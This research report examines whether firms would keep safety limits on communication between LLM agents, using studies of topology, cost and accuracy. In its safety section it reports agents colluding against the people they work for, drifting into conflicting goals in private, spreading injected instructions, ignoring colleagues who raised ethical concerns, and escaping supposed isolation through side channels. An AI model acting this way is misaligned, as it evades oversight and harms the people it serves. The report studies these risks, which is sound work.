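# When firms would keep or abandon safety-motivated limits on AI agent communication

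## What the limits are and how a firm would weigh them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Several agents working on one task or in one environment form a multi-agent system. They usually send each other messages and work on the same files, and some researchers want to restrict this communication for safety. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists the boundary between agents as one of five that a safe system should enforce. Such a restriction can save a firm money, which gives the firm its own reason to keep it, but it can also make the agents worse at their work. Whether a firm would keep the restriction voluntarily depends largely on which of these effects it has and how large they are.

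### Agents and the channels between them

A single agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the history so far, picks an action such as a search or a command, adds the result to the history and picks again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system by its agents, the environment they share, an orchestration policy (the rules for handing out work and combining results) and a communication topology (who may send messages to whom).

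Several agents can work in parallel, and each can specialise, but no agent sees everything. An agent working alone has access to its whole history, while agents in a team must condense what they know into messages and lose some of it. Kim and colleagues measure the extra work as coordination overhead, (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%, where T is the amount of work each arrangement needs for the same task. If one agent finishes in 10 turns and a team takes 25, the overhead is 150 per cent. The firm pays for this extra work because providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

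A firm can limit communication by restricting which agents can message each other (the topology), what state they share, or what form their messages take. Shared state means files, memory, task lists or services that several agents can read or write, and information can pass through it without any message. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), one manager agent directed eight coding agents that had no links to each other, but all nine worked in one shared folder, where any of them could read what another had written. Banning messages while leaving such a folder open only partly limits communication. Agents may also find other routes, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July 2026.

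Limits on form restrict what a permitted message may look like. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two teams with different message formats. Members of one team wrote free-form emails to a contact list, while coders on the other could only ask a colleague to approve a piece of work and receive a yes or a no with comments. They chose these formats to imitate real deployments, not to enforce a safety rule. A firm might also require readable text, which would exclude hidden-vector messages, where agents pass each other a model's internal numbers.

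Four topologies cover most of the range for five agents, A to E. A link here is a pair of agents that may message each other.

- **Isolated:** nobody messages anybody during the work, so there are 0 links. Kim and colleagues call this "independent"; each agent hands its finished output to a final step that merely joins the pieces.
- **Hub-only:** A coordinates, and B, C, D and E each exchange messages with A alone. That makes 4 links. Papers call it centralized, a star, or hub-and-spoke.
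- **Sparse:** each agent hears from a few others. In a ring, A talks to B and E, B talks to A and C, and so on round, which makes 5 links.
- **All-to-all:** every agent may message every other, which makes 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links. Papers call it decentralized, or a mesh.

The differences in the number of links grow with the team. A team of n agents has 0 links if none may communicate, n − 1 with a hub, n in a ring and n(n − 1)/2 if all may talk to all. For twenty agents, that is 0, 19, 20 and 190 links. In a ring or hub, agents without a direct link can still communicate through others. In the ring, news from A reaches C through B. In the hub-only team, everything passes through A, which can check or garble it.

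### The safety reasons

The most obvious reason to limit communication is that errors and malicious instructions spread. Jing and colleagues review work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads, and describe how one compromised agent can pass such commands to others. How the agents are connected and what memory they share then determine how fast the damage spreads and how hard it is to undo. Agents can also collude by coordinating against the interests of the people they work for. Even agents with no instruction to collude can drift into conflicting goals when they communicate in private, according to research reviewed in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). A group can also pursue an aim that no person set. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent when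 treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their simplest example is a learning system in which an actor picks whatever a critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Together they behave as if they were maximising reward, although neither does so on its own.

That example is harmless and shows only that this can happen. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) comes closer to a demonstration with language models. For some models and some pairs of opinions, groups of identical agents that settled on one opinion when they started evenly split settled on the opposite one when enough of them held it at the start. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue on theoretical grounds that agents that can each be proven safe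 may still be unsafe together. So a firm cannot infer a team's safety from tests of its members.

The evidence is mixed on whether teams with fewer links are safer. Shen and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same twelve tasks, in which the profitable answer conflicted with the developer's rules of conduct. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on conduct. Human raters who did not know the source of the consultancy proposals scored the teams' proposals at 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' at 0.72. But when the researchers varied structure, size, roles and connectivity across 90 teams, structure made little difference, and hub-and-spoke teams did slightly worse on both business goals and conduct. In some runs, the harm came from agents no longer emailing colleagues who had raised ethical concerns. The gap between teams and single agents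 nearly vanished in two of three settings with the newer Opus 4.5, and there was little or no gap with the GPT models.

In a stronger challenge to limits, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. When both ran on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the test, the nine-agent hub team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. A group chat open to all nine agents recovered part of the loss on two of the more capable models. The reliable fix was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the riskiest topology depended on the test. The star did worst on harmful requests to browser agents. On malicious code, the worst was a chain, where each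 agent passes work to the next. It scored 42.5 per cent on the paper's measure of harm, against 17.5 for the star and 20.6 for the mesh. A firm therefore needs evidence that a limit improves safety on the particular task, and may reasonably doubt that it does.

### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers have an older term for the cost side, the "alignment tax", which is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by choosing the safer version of a system. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. Both research alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment on that post, the researcher Rohin Shah explained the tax as the extra technical cost of safety.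 According to *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, there is no reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, and the safe version is useless if the tax is maximal. The entry also gives Christiano's two remedies, finding actors willing to pay the tax or reducing it.

Early measurements showed that the alignment tax can be negative, with performance improving instead of falling. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before a model's input, then tested the model on Python programming. Small models wrote worse code with this preamble, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better code. When asked to predict the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the preamble. The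 researchers titled this section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described three burdens of aligning an AI system in his 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system. A development tax is the effort and money spent on safety work, such as researchers' time and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one fit for release, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3. Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax in money by asking how much extra computation the safer system needs to match the unaligned one. If it must attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100 per cent.

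A communication limit mainly imposes the performance tax, which recurs on every task while the limit stands, as failures or extra attempts. This tax may also be negative, because messages use tokens and agents can waste effort on them. The development tax is small if the limit is only a setting, as in the software that Srinivasan and colleagues released, where one configuration file states which agents may contact which. The development tax grows if the firm has to close every side channel and check that it stays closed. Time to deployment hardly changes, since nobody has to retrain a model. A worker that waits for its coordinator does cause delay, but that delay is part of running each task.

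According to Leike's essay, even a company without competitors has reason to avoid a safety method that significantly weakens or delays its product, because customers pay less for a weaker product and each day of delay means lost sales. Competition adds to this pressure.

### The firm's decision rule

Consider a firm that can run the same agents with free communication ("open") or with a limit ("limited"). Its expected profit on a task is the value of a solved task times the chance of solving it, minus the running cost, minus whatever it expects to lose through accidents. Comparing the two versions and rearranging gives the rule. The firm keeps the limit if

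v(p_open − p_limited) ≤ (c_open − c_limited) + R

All amounts are in money per task:

- v is what a solved task is worth to the firm.
- p_open and p_limited are the success rates, that is, the shares of tasks the agents solve without and with the limit.
- c_open and c_limited are the costs of a task in tokens and delay, with delay converted into money.
- R is the fall in the firm's own expected losses that the limit brings about: fewer damaged systems, leaked secrets, departing customers or fines.

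The left side is the value of the tasks that the limit prevents the agents from solving. The right side is what the limit saves. This comparison gives no prediction until someone fills in the numbers. Kim and colleagues' measurements make that possible for p and partly for c. Three situations follow, illustrated with invented figures and v = $10.

**The limit pays for itself.** Suppose the open team solves 62 per cent of tasks and costs $1.50 per task, while the limited team solves 60 per cent and costs $0.90. The limit loses the firm $0.20 of value per task but saves it $0.60. The firm would keep the limit even if R were zero, so keeping it does not show that the firm would accept a cost for safety.

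**The limit costs little.** Suppose instead that the open team solves 65 per cent of tasks at $1.20 per task, and the limited team performs as before. The limit forfeits $0.50 per task and saves $0.30, so the firm would keep it only if R is more than $0.20. If one open task in 10,000 ends in an accident that costs the firm $5,000, and the limit halves that risk, R is $0.25 and the firm keeps the limit for a gain of five cents per task.

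**The limit is expensive.** If the open team solves 80 per cent at $1.20, the limit forfeits $2.00 and saves $0.30, a net loss of $1.70. An R of $0.25 is too small to cover that loss, so the firm drops the limit.

The same limit can move from one situation to another even if the firm's attitude to safety doesn't change. Suppose token prices fall by three quarters in the first example and delay plays no part in the cost. The saving shrinks from $0.60 to $0.15, which no longer covers the value of the lost successes, so the limit is worth keeping only if R makes up the difference. A rise in v has a similar effect because each lost success then costs more. The firm can measure p and c within days by running both versions side by side, but it mostly has to guess R, which depends on rare accidents. A manager may lower that guess after a year without accidents. R can also be negative if the limit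 removes a channel through which agents would have warned each other.

R covers only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out external harm, meaning harm to people outside the firm. The sepsis experiment shows the effect of such an omission. Srinivasan and colleagues computed the business score only from the cost of treating a patient, which they set at $4,000, and the cost of sending one home, which they set at $500. A patient sent home with undetected sepsis dies, but the decision still counts as a $3,500 saving in the business score.

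External harm enters R when the firm has to bear it, for example through court-awarded damages or a regulator's fine. In the third example, suppose the limit also spares outsiders an expected $2.00 of harm per task. Counting the benefits to everyone, the limit is worth keeping, since $0.30 + $0.25 + $2.00 = $2.55, which exceeds the $2.00 of lost value. The firm still drops the limit unless law or liability makes it bear at least $1.45 of the outsiders' $2.00, nearly three quarters.

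## Experiments that cut messages to save tokens

Token costs are the easiest part of the decision rule for a firm to measure, and several research groups have tried to reduce them by removing messages between agents. These groups wanted cheaper and more accurate answers, not safety. Their results are still relevant to whether a firm would restrict communication for its own benefit, and whether it would cut the links that a safety team wants cut.

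### Why all-to-all discussion is expensive

In a typical team discussion, every agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and answers again. Each of n agents receives messages from n − 1 others, so one round takes n(n − 1) messages. If each agent receives messages from only k others, a round takes nk messages. For ten agents and k = 2, that is 20 messages instead of 90.

In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) estimate token use by multiplying the number of messages per round by the number of rounds and the average message length. If ten agents talk for three rounds in 300-token messages, all-to-all discussion uses 270 messages and 81,000 tokens, while the sparse version uses 60 messages and 18,000 tokens.

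The difference is much smaller in small teams. Four agents exchange 12 messages a round if each hears from all the others and 8 if each hears from two. Most of the experiments below used three to six agents, so they tested teams with relatively little to gain from cutting messages. The estimate also covers only communication. Each agent uses additional tokens to read the question and reason about it, even if it receives no messages.

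*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) was an early study of this approach. According to Gou and Liu, it compared several fixed sparse communication patterns and found that they could match or beat full discussion on reasoning tasks with fewer tokens. Later researchers let the pattern vary with the question. Gou and Liu's own system, DySCo, picks new links in every round. For each agent, it scores the possible senders. A sender's score rises with its track record, its confidence, its disagreement with the receiver and the relevance of its role, and falls with the expected length of its message. The agent then hears from the k highest-scoring senders.

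### How one pruning method works

In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) start with a team of agents that another program has already designed for a question, and look for links and agents that the team can do without.

1. **Block one link.** They run the team five times as designed and five times with one agent's message to another withheld. Roles, prompts and all other links stay the same.
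2. **Measure the effect on accuracy.** The effect is the share of correct answers with the link minus the share without it. If the team does better without the link, the effect counts as zero.
3. **Measure the effect on consistency.** They sort the five final answers into groups with the same meaning and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Entropy is zero if all five answers agree and rises as they scatter. A link earns credit if blocking it raises the entropy.
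4. **Combine the two.** The link's score is 0.8 times the accuracy effect plus 0.2 times the rise in entropy, divided by its maximum of log 5.
5. **Cut to a budget.** They keep the links with the highest scores. If the budget also calls for fewer agents, they drop those whose remaining links score lowest in total, along with every link to them. Agents that the team needs to take in the question or write the final answer always stay.

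Suppose a team answers correctly in all five runs with a link and in three of five without it, and the two wrong answers are the same. The accuracy effect is 0.4. Entropy rises from 0 to 0.67, which is 0.42 of the maximum, so the link scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.40. If blocking a link makes no difference, the link scores zero and is among the first to be removed.

These trials use many tokens, because each link takes ten runs of the whole team. Li and colleagues therefore ran them on only 40 sample questions per benchmark and used the results to train a small neural network. The network predicts what to keep from the question, the agents' roles and the existing links, with no further trials. Their reported savings leave out this preparation. For teams with six links, 40 questions take 2,400 team runs. If pruning then saves a quarter of the tokens on each new question, a firm would need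 about 9,600 questions to recover the tokens used in the trials. That is realistic for a firm with a steady stream of similar tasks, but less so for one whose tasks keep changing.

### Most of the saving comes from removing agents

Li and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks. Four consist of maths word problems. The fifth, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and the sixth, HumanEval, asks for short Python functions. The results below are for teams that a program called G-Designer put together.

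| Links removed | Agents removed | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.63 | – |
| 25% | None | 90.05 | 1.7% |
| 50% | None | 89.77 | 2.2% |
| 75% | None | 90.13 | 5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 90.71 | 25.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 89.01 | 23.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 88.71 | 42.6% |

Removing three quarters of the links saved only about 5 per cent of the tokens, because every agent still did its own reasoning. The large savings came from removing agents. A firm that wants to save tokens therefore has a much stronger reason to run a smaller team than to restrict communication within the team. The restriction also barely reduced accuracy, so both sides of the decision rule are close to zero. Such a firm has little reason either to drop the limit or to put effort into keeping it.

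When heavier pruning removed 40 per cent of the agents, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 6.52 points, or about eight of the 124 problems. Li and colleagues suspect that accuracy falls most on code because agents in different roles complement each other in writing and checking it. The gains from mild pruning are less certain, since the 1.09-point gain on MMLU amounts to fewer than two of 153 questions. It seems safer to conclude that mild pruning did no harm than that it improved the teams.

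The method also worked on teams from three other design programs. Across all four, it saved between 20.1 and 25.6 per cent of tokens and raised average accuracy by 0.44 to 1.09 points, though accuracy fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of program and benchmark. When Li and colleagues instead removed links at random, most of the resulting teams did worse on MMLU and HumanEval than the original team.

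In two of their examples, the team's answer was different without one of its agents, once for the worse and once for the better. The first question asked which worker uses a "paddy wagon". The full team correctly answered "police officer", helped by an agent that supplied the link between the two terms. Without that agent, another agent took the phrase to mean a wagon for rice and passed this reading on, and the team answered "rice farmer". The second question asked how many apps someone had deleted from a phone that held 59 files and 15 apps, after they deleted some of each and had 12 apps left. In the full team, one agent confused files with apps, the other agents copied the mistake, and the team answered 47. The smaller team correctly answered 3. Both comparisons rest on separate runs with some randomness, so the missing agent may not be the cause.

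### Errors and insights spread through the same links

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off directly in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave MMLU questions to six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles. They varied the links between agents from all-to-all to a chain, removing links at random to create the networks in between.

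For the first test they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. They then checked whether the team's final answer also became wrong. For the second they took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer, to see whether the team would now get it right. In both cases they computed, for each topology,

(1/N) Σ (flip_i / √d_i),

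where N is the number of agents, flip_i is 1 if changing agent i's output changes whether the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and d_i is the number of agent i's links. Dividing by √d_i gives less weight to well-connected agents, which would be expected to have more influence.

Wrong answers spread most in the all-to-all team and up to 19 per cent less in the chain. But the chain was also the worst at spreading right answers, which spread 10.5 per cent more with all-to-all links. Accuracy on the ordinary task was highest in teams with a number of links between these two extremes, which blocked many errors without losing too many good ideas. Shen, Liu and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement gives accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few.

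The same paper's later tests used GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, an old model, and showed a similar pattern, even though a team of stronger agents may have fewer errors to contain. Averaged over the same six benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, an all-to-all team scored 82.16 per cent, a chain 84.53 and a team with random links 85.33. The all-to-all team also scored lower than a single agent reasoning step by step, which scored 82.84. Density cannot fully explain these differences, because a structured debate, which also uses many messages, scored 87.53.

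### Systems that design a topology for each task

Researchers have since tried to improve on such fixed patterns by fitting the topology to the task. In *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model first proposes ready-made groups of agents, such as a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic checker working in sequence. A second model then selects groups for the question and sets which groups pass their results to which. Chen and colleagues trained this second model on the smallest teams that had solved the sample questions. With GPT-4o, GoAgent averaged 93.84 per cent on the six benchmarks. It used 17 per cent fewer tokens than the best competing method on the two benchmarks where they counted tokens, MMLU and the maths set GSM8K.

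In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues instead let each agent choose its own links. Two specialists and a reviewer work for two or three rounds before a final agent writes the answer. In every round, each of the three has six options. It can work alone, send its output to everyone, query one colleague, collect everyone's output, pass its work on for checking or debate with one partner. A small neural network learns which option to choose from the reward

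w_acc × accuracy − w_tok × min(tokens / 10,000, 1).

For runs on GPT-OSS:120B, an open model from OpenAI, Jiang and colleagues set w_acc to 1.25 and w_tok to 0.10. Using the full 10,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward as much as losing 8 percentage points of accuracy (0.10 / 1.25 = 0.08). This reward is close to the firm's decision rule without R, since it increases with accuracy and decreases with token use but doesn't account for accidents.

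On seven benchmarks of coding, reasoning and competition mathematics, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.73 per cent. AutoGen, a ready-made framework for agent teams, scored 68.60, the best competing method for learning a topology 60.37, and a single agent 48.73. On the 70 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens in total, against 471,000 to 2.71 million for the other multi-agent methods. Some of the tests are small. Its 10-point lead on one mathematics competition, for example, is a difference of three problems out of 30.

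Much of the saving came from adjusting communication to the task's difficulty. The agents often worked alone on coding problems that the model could already solve, but mostly sent their work to everyone on hard mathematics. They also tended to start with few links and add more in later rounds.

Jiang and colleagues also varied w_acc while holding w_tok fixed, using Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Token use grew as accuracy became more valuable relative to tokens. A fall in token prices would probably have the same effect.

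### Whether the savings also buy safety

A topology that uses fewer tokens can also be safer in some ways. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, the trained system's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.86 points, while AutoGen's fell by 10. The trained system had given that agent fewer outgoing links. Chen and colleagues planted malicious instructions in one of GoAgent's agents, and GoAgent still scored 89.54 per cent. But these tests measured only whether answers were wrong. Such a system would have no basis for cutting off an agent that answers correctly while leaking data or passing on hidden instructions.

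Having few links does not in itself protect a system either. When Shen, Liu and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, chains and trees lost up to 11.8 per cent of their performance, possibly because an agent in a chain has no other agent to check a bad message against. In their earlier test, the chain had been the best at containing a single wrong answer. The chain was also the worst topology for malicious code in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*.

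A more basic problem is that these methods select links for usefulness rather than safety. Li and colleagues keep the links that do most to make the team's final answer correct or consistent, and remove those that do least. But an agent that relies on another agent's useful messages may also act on a malicious instruction that arrives through the same link, so a safety team might want to cut or monitor some of the links that pruning preserves. Similarly, giving an accurate agent many links helps the team only as long as nobody has compromised that agent.

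A cap on messages per round may also do little to stop a bad instruction from spreading if the senders change. In DySCo, an agent that receives messages from two agents in one round may receive them from two others in the next. When Gou and Liu argue that the agents will reach agreement, they assume that information can get from every agent to every other over several rounds. To contain a bad instruction, a safety team would need to keep some agents separated throughout the task.

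Such a permanent barrier conflicts with Agent Q-Mix's approach of adding links on hard problems. A firm with a fixed limit couldn't add links on the tasks where its agents most need help, and these may also be the tasks for which customers pay most. The average harm from a limit across all tasks could then look small even though the firm has a strong reason to make exceptions. A firm can also save on communication without removing links, either by shortening the messages, as Gou and Liu do, or by switching to hidden-vector messages, which people cannot read.

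A simple fixed rule lowered accuracy only slightly in Li and colleagues' tests of topologies drawn by hand. All-to-all teams averaged 88.5 per cent across the six benchmarks, and star-shaped (hub-only) teams averaged 87.8. If a solved task is worth $10, the hub costs the firm about seven cents per task in lost successes. Most of the loss came from HumanEval, where accuracy fell from 87.09 per cent with all-to-all links to 83.25 with the star. But a single agent reasoning step by step averaged 88.4, so a firm had little reason to use either kind of team on these tasks.

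The tasks are also short. The agent teams in Li and colleagues' main experiment used about 5,500 tokens per question, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested GoAgent mainly on static reasoning problems. An agent that works for hours with a browser or a terminal may discover things that other agents need to know, so withholding a message could do far more harm than it does on a multiple-choice question. Kim and colleagues' experiments, which gave agents tools and longer tasks, are a better test of that harm.

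## A controlled comparison of five ways to organise agents

Kim and colleagues at Google Research, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first version of their study in December 2025. It covered four benchmarks, and a later revision added two. They were looking for the most effective way to organise agents, not a safety measure. But their isolated and hub-only teams amount to communication limits, as does using a single agent, which has no others to communicate with.

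### The five arrangements

- **One agent** works alone for up to 10 steps.
- **Isolated team:** three agents work separately, with no comparison of their outputs and no vote at the end.
- **Hub-only team:** a coordinator hands out work to three agents and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds.
- **All-to-all team:** three agents debate directly with each other for three rounds.
- **Hybrid team:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

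Kim and colleagues tested these five arrangements with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran all nine models on four benchmarks but only eight on the two later ones, because Anthropic had withdrawn one of its models by then. This gives 4 × 45 + 2 × 40 = 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark.

The hub-only team had three links, one between the coordinator and each of three workers. The all-to-all team also had three, because its three agents all talked to each other. The two teams exchanged messages at about the same rate, 0.39 and 0.41 per turn. The study therefore shows what happens when messages have to pass through a coordinator, but not what a firm would save by having fewer messages. That saving would appear only in larger teams.

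A team might do better simply because it uses more computation, so Kim and colleagues tried to give every arrangement the same amount. They kept prompts and tools identical, capped the number of steps and reported an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for both single agents and teams. But an all-to-all team could take up to 27 steps (3 agents × 3 rounds × 3 steps), while the single agent could take up to 10. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies that compare teams with single agents, classes the matching as approximate. If the teams did get more computation, the study overstates their gains.

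### Teams help on some tasks and hurt on others

The table gives average success rates in per cent across the models.

| Benchmark | One agent | Isolated | Hub-only | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
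| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 |

The hybrid team took the most turns, and on every benchmark a cheaper arrangement did better.

The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. On Finance Agent, a single agent went through its sources one by one and covered too few of them. In a hub-only team, one agent could read news and regulation, another company filings, and a third could look at the effect on operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. PlanCraft tasks can't be divided this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check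 an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a mathematical reason for this pattern. Messages can add information only if the agents start with different evidence. If they all start with the same evidence, messages may still help a model to think, but so may using the same number of tokens for more attempts by one agent.

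How much a limit reduces performance depends on which pieces of information can still inform the answer. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the number of ones is odd. They need all three bits, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. Cutting off one agent therefore makes communication useless, but sending all three bits to a hub loses nothing. Real agents may also fail to use the information they receive. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among copies of an open model and let them debate, they did worse than random guessing among the four options.

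A small test on a simulated Mars rover fits the same account. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared one model that received the whole scenario with a team of agents that divided up telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The team took much more time and many more tokens, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

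### What the overhead figures count

Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58 per cent for isolated teams, 263 per cent for all-to-all, 285 per cent for hub-only and 515 per cent for hybrid. These percentages match the increase in turns over a single agent, where a turn is an exchange in which a model reasons and responds. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and an all-to-all team took 26.1, which is 263 per cent more. Isolated teams averaged 11.4 turns, hub-only teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3.

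Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues describe the same percentages both as extra messages and as larger token budgets. The second description conflicts with their statement that all arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens. If that statement covers every kind of token, a team takes shorter turns and costs no more than one agent. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens suggest a result in between, with an all-to-all team using about 2.9 times as many tokens as a single agent and a hub-only team about 3.1 times.

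The overheads are also averages, and Kim and colleagues apply them to every benchmark, although a team may well need many more turns to browse the web than to craft a wall. The averages probably come from the study's first four benchmarks, since the single-agent success rate listed beside them, 46.6 per cent, is the mean across those four. The break-even values below use these averages and assume that every turn costs the same, so they are only rough estimates.

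### Break-even values for a firm

If one agent's attempt costs 1 unit, an isolated team costs 1.58 units, an all-to-all team 3.63 and a hub-only team 3.85. If the firm expects no savings from fewer accidents (R = 0), the decision rule compares only the value of extra successes with their cost.

On BrowseComp-Plus, an all-to-all team solves 2.9 percentage points more tasks than one agent and costs 2.63 units more. The two are equally profitable when

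v × 0.029 = 2.63, so v = 2.63 / 0.029 ≈ 91.

If one agent's attempt costs 10 cents, a solved task must be worth more than about $9.10 before the firm gains from letting several agents talk. Below that value, it would use one agent and have no communication to limit. Isolated teams solve about 35 per cent fewer tasks than one agent and cost more. The hub-only team also solves fewer tasks than the all-to-all team and costs more.

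The figure of 91 depends heavily on the cost assumption. With the token ratio of 2.9, the break-even value falls to about 65 units. If the teams really used no more tokens than one agent, all-to-all messaging would be worth using at any value.

On Finance Agent, the hub-only team solves 2.2 percentage points more of the tasks than the all-to-all team and costs 0.22 units more, so it is more profitable when a solved task is worth more than 0.22 / 0.022 = 10 units. The firm can also choose one agent or an isolated team. The isolated team becomes more profitable than one agent when a solved task is worth about 3 units (0.58 / 0.20), and the hub-only team becomes more profitable than the isolated team at about 27 units (2.27 / 0.083). All-to-all messaging is never the most profitable of the four, so on this type of work a firm would choose some restriction at any task value, even if it cared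 nothing for safety.

Most Finance Agent tasks are probably worth more than 27 units. A question typically takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes, or $15 to $30 of labour at $60 an hour. 27 units would exceed $15 only if one agent's attempt cost more than 55 cents. For work this valuable, the success rate matters far more than the token bill, so saving tokens would give firms little reason to keep a limit that makes the agents worse.

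Chance could explain some of these differences. If every attempt is treated as independent, the 95 per cent margin is roughly 6 points on the 2.2-point gap between hub-only and all-to-all teams on Finance Agent, and about 4 points on the 2.9-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus. The hub's advantage over all-to-all messaging may therefore be due to chance, as may the advantage of all-to-all messaging over one agent on BrowseComp-Plus. On Finance Agent, both communicating teams beat one agent by 26 to 28 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

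For a firm that already runs an all-to-all team, switching to a hub matters most on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, where all-to-all teams did best. The hub's success rates there were 2.8 and 4.3 percentage points lower, respectively. If a solved task is worth $10, the firm would lose 28 or 43 cents per task, compared with about seven cents in Li and colleagues' tests on word problems and short programs. The hub also took slightly more turns, so switching would save nothing. The firm would keep the hub only if it expected the hub to prevent accidents costing at least as much per task as it lost by switching.

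### Errors in teams that nobody checks

In a January 2026 post on the Google Research site, Kim and colleagues presented the choice of arrangement as a safety feature. They wrote that isolated teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while the coordinator in a hub-only team limited the factor to 4.4. The factor for all-to-all teams was 7.8. Kim and colleagues described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That description could suggest that isolated teams give 17 times as many wrong answers.

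The revised paper separates two measures. The trace-level factor of 17.2 is based on traces, which are records of everything the agents did during a run. It uses the tokens in these traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The task-level factor cannot exceed 1.87, far below 17, because a single agent failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average and a team that failed every time would score 1 / 0.534. Isolated teams failed on 63.0 per cent, a factor of 1.18, and hub-only teams on 53.7 per cent, a factor of 1.01. A mistake can also cause a lot of repeated work without changing the outcome, either because an agent eventually corrects it or because the task would have failed anyway. The task-level factor is therefore the relevant one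 for a firm's success rate. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, trace-level amplification by itself did not significantly predict success once the model included the other measures of coordination.

A coordinator caught some kinds of mistake. In 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, single agents left out a fact they had already established. The rate was 24.1 per cent in isolated teams, 11.2 in all-to-all teams and 8.3 in teams with a hub. Hybrid teams had misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4 per cent of cases, against 1.8 for teams with a hub. These are all ordinary mistakes, and the study did not test whether a coordinator would stop a malicious instruction or an agent that deliberately misleads the others.

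The isolated teams exchanged no messages, and nobody compared their outputs at the end. Their poor results could come from the missing check as much as from the missing communication. A firm could keep its agents isolated while they work and still use a vote or a reviewer to check their outputs afterwards.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an experiment in which five copies of a model either debated or voted without seeing each other's answers. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, debate 71.5 per cent and voting 74.7 per cent. Voting was also cheaper than debate on those questions. However, it needs answers that a simple program can compare, such as options A to D, so it would be harder to use on a financial report or a software repair.

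### Whether stronger models gain less from talking

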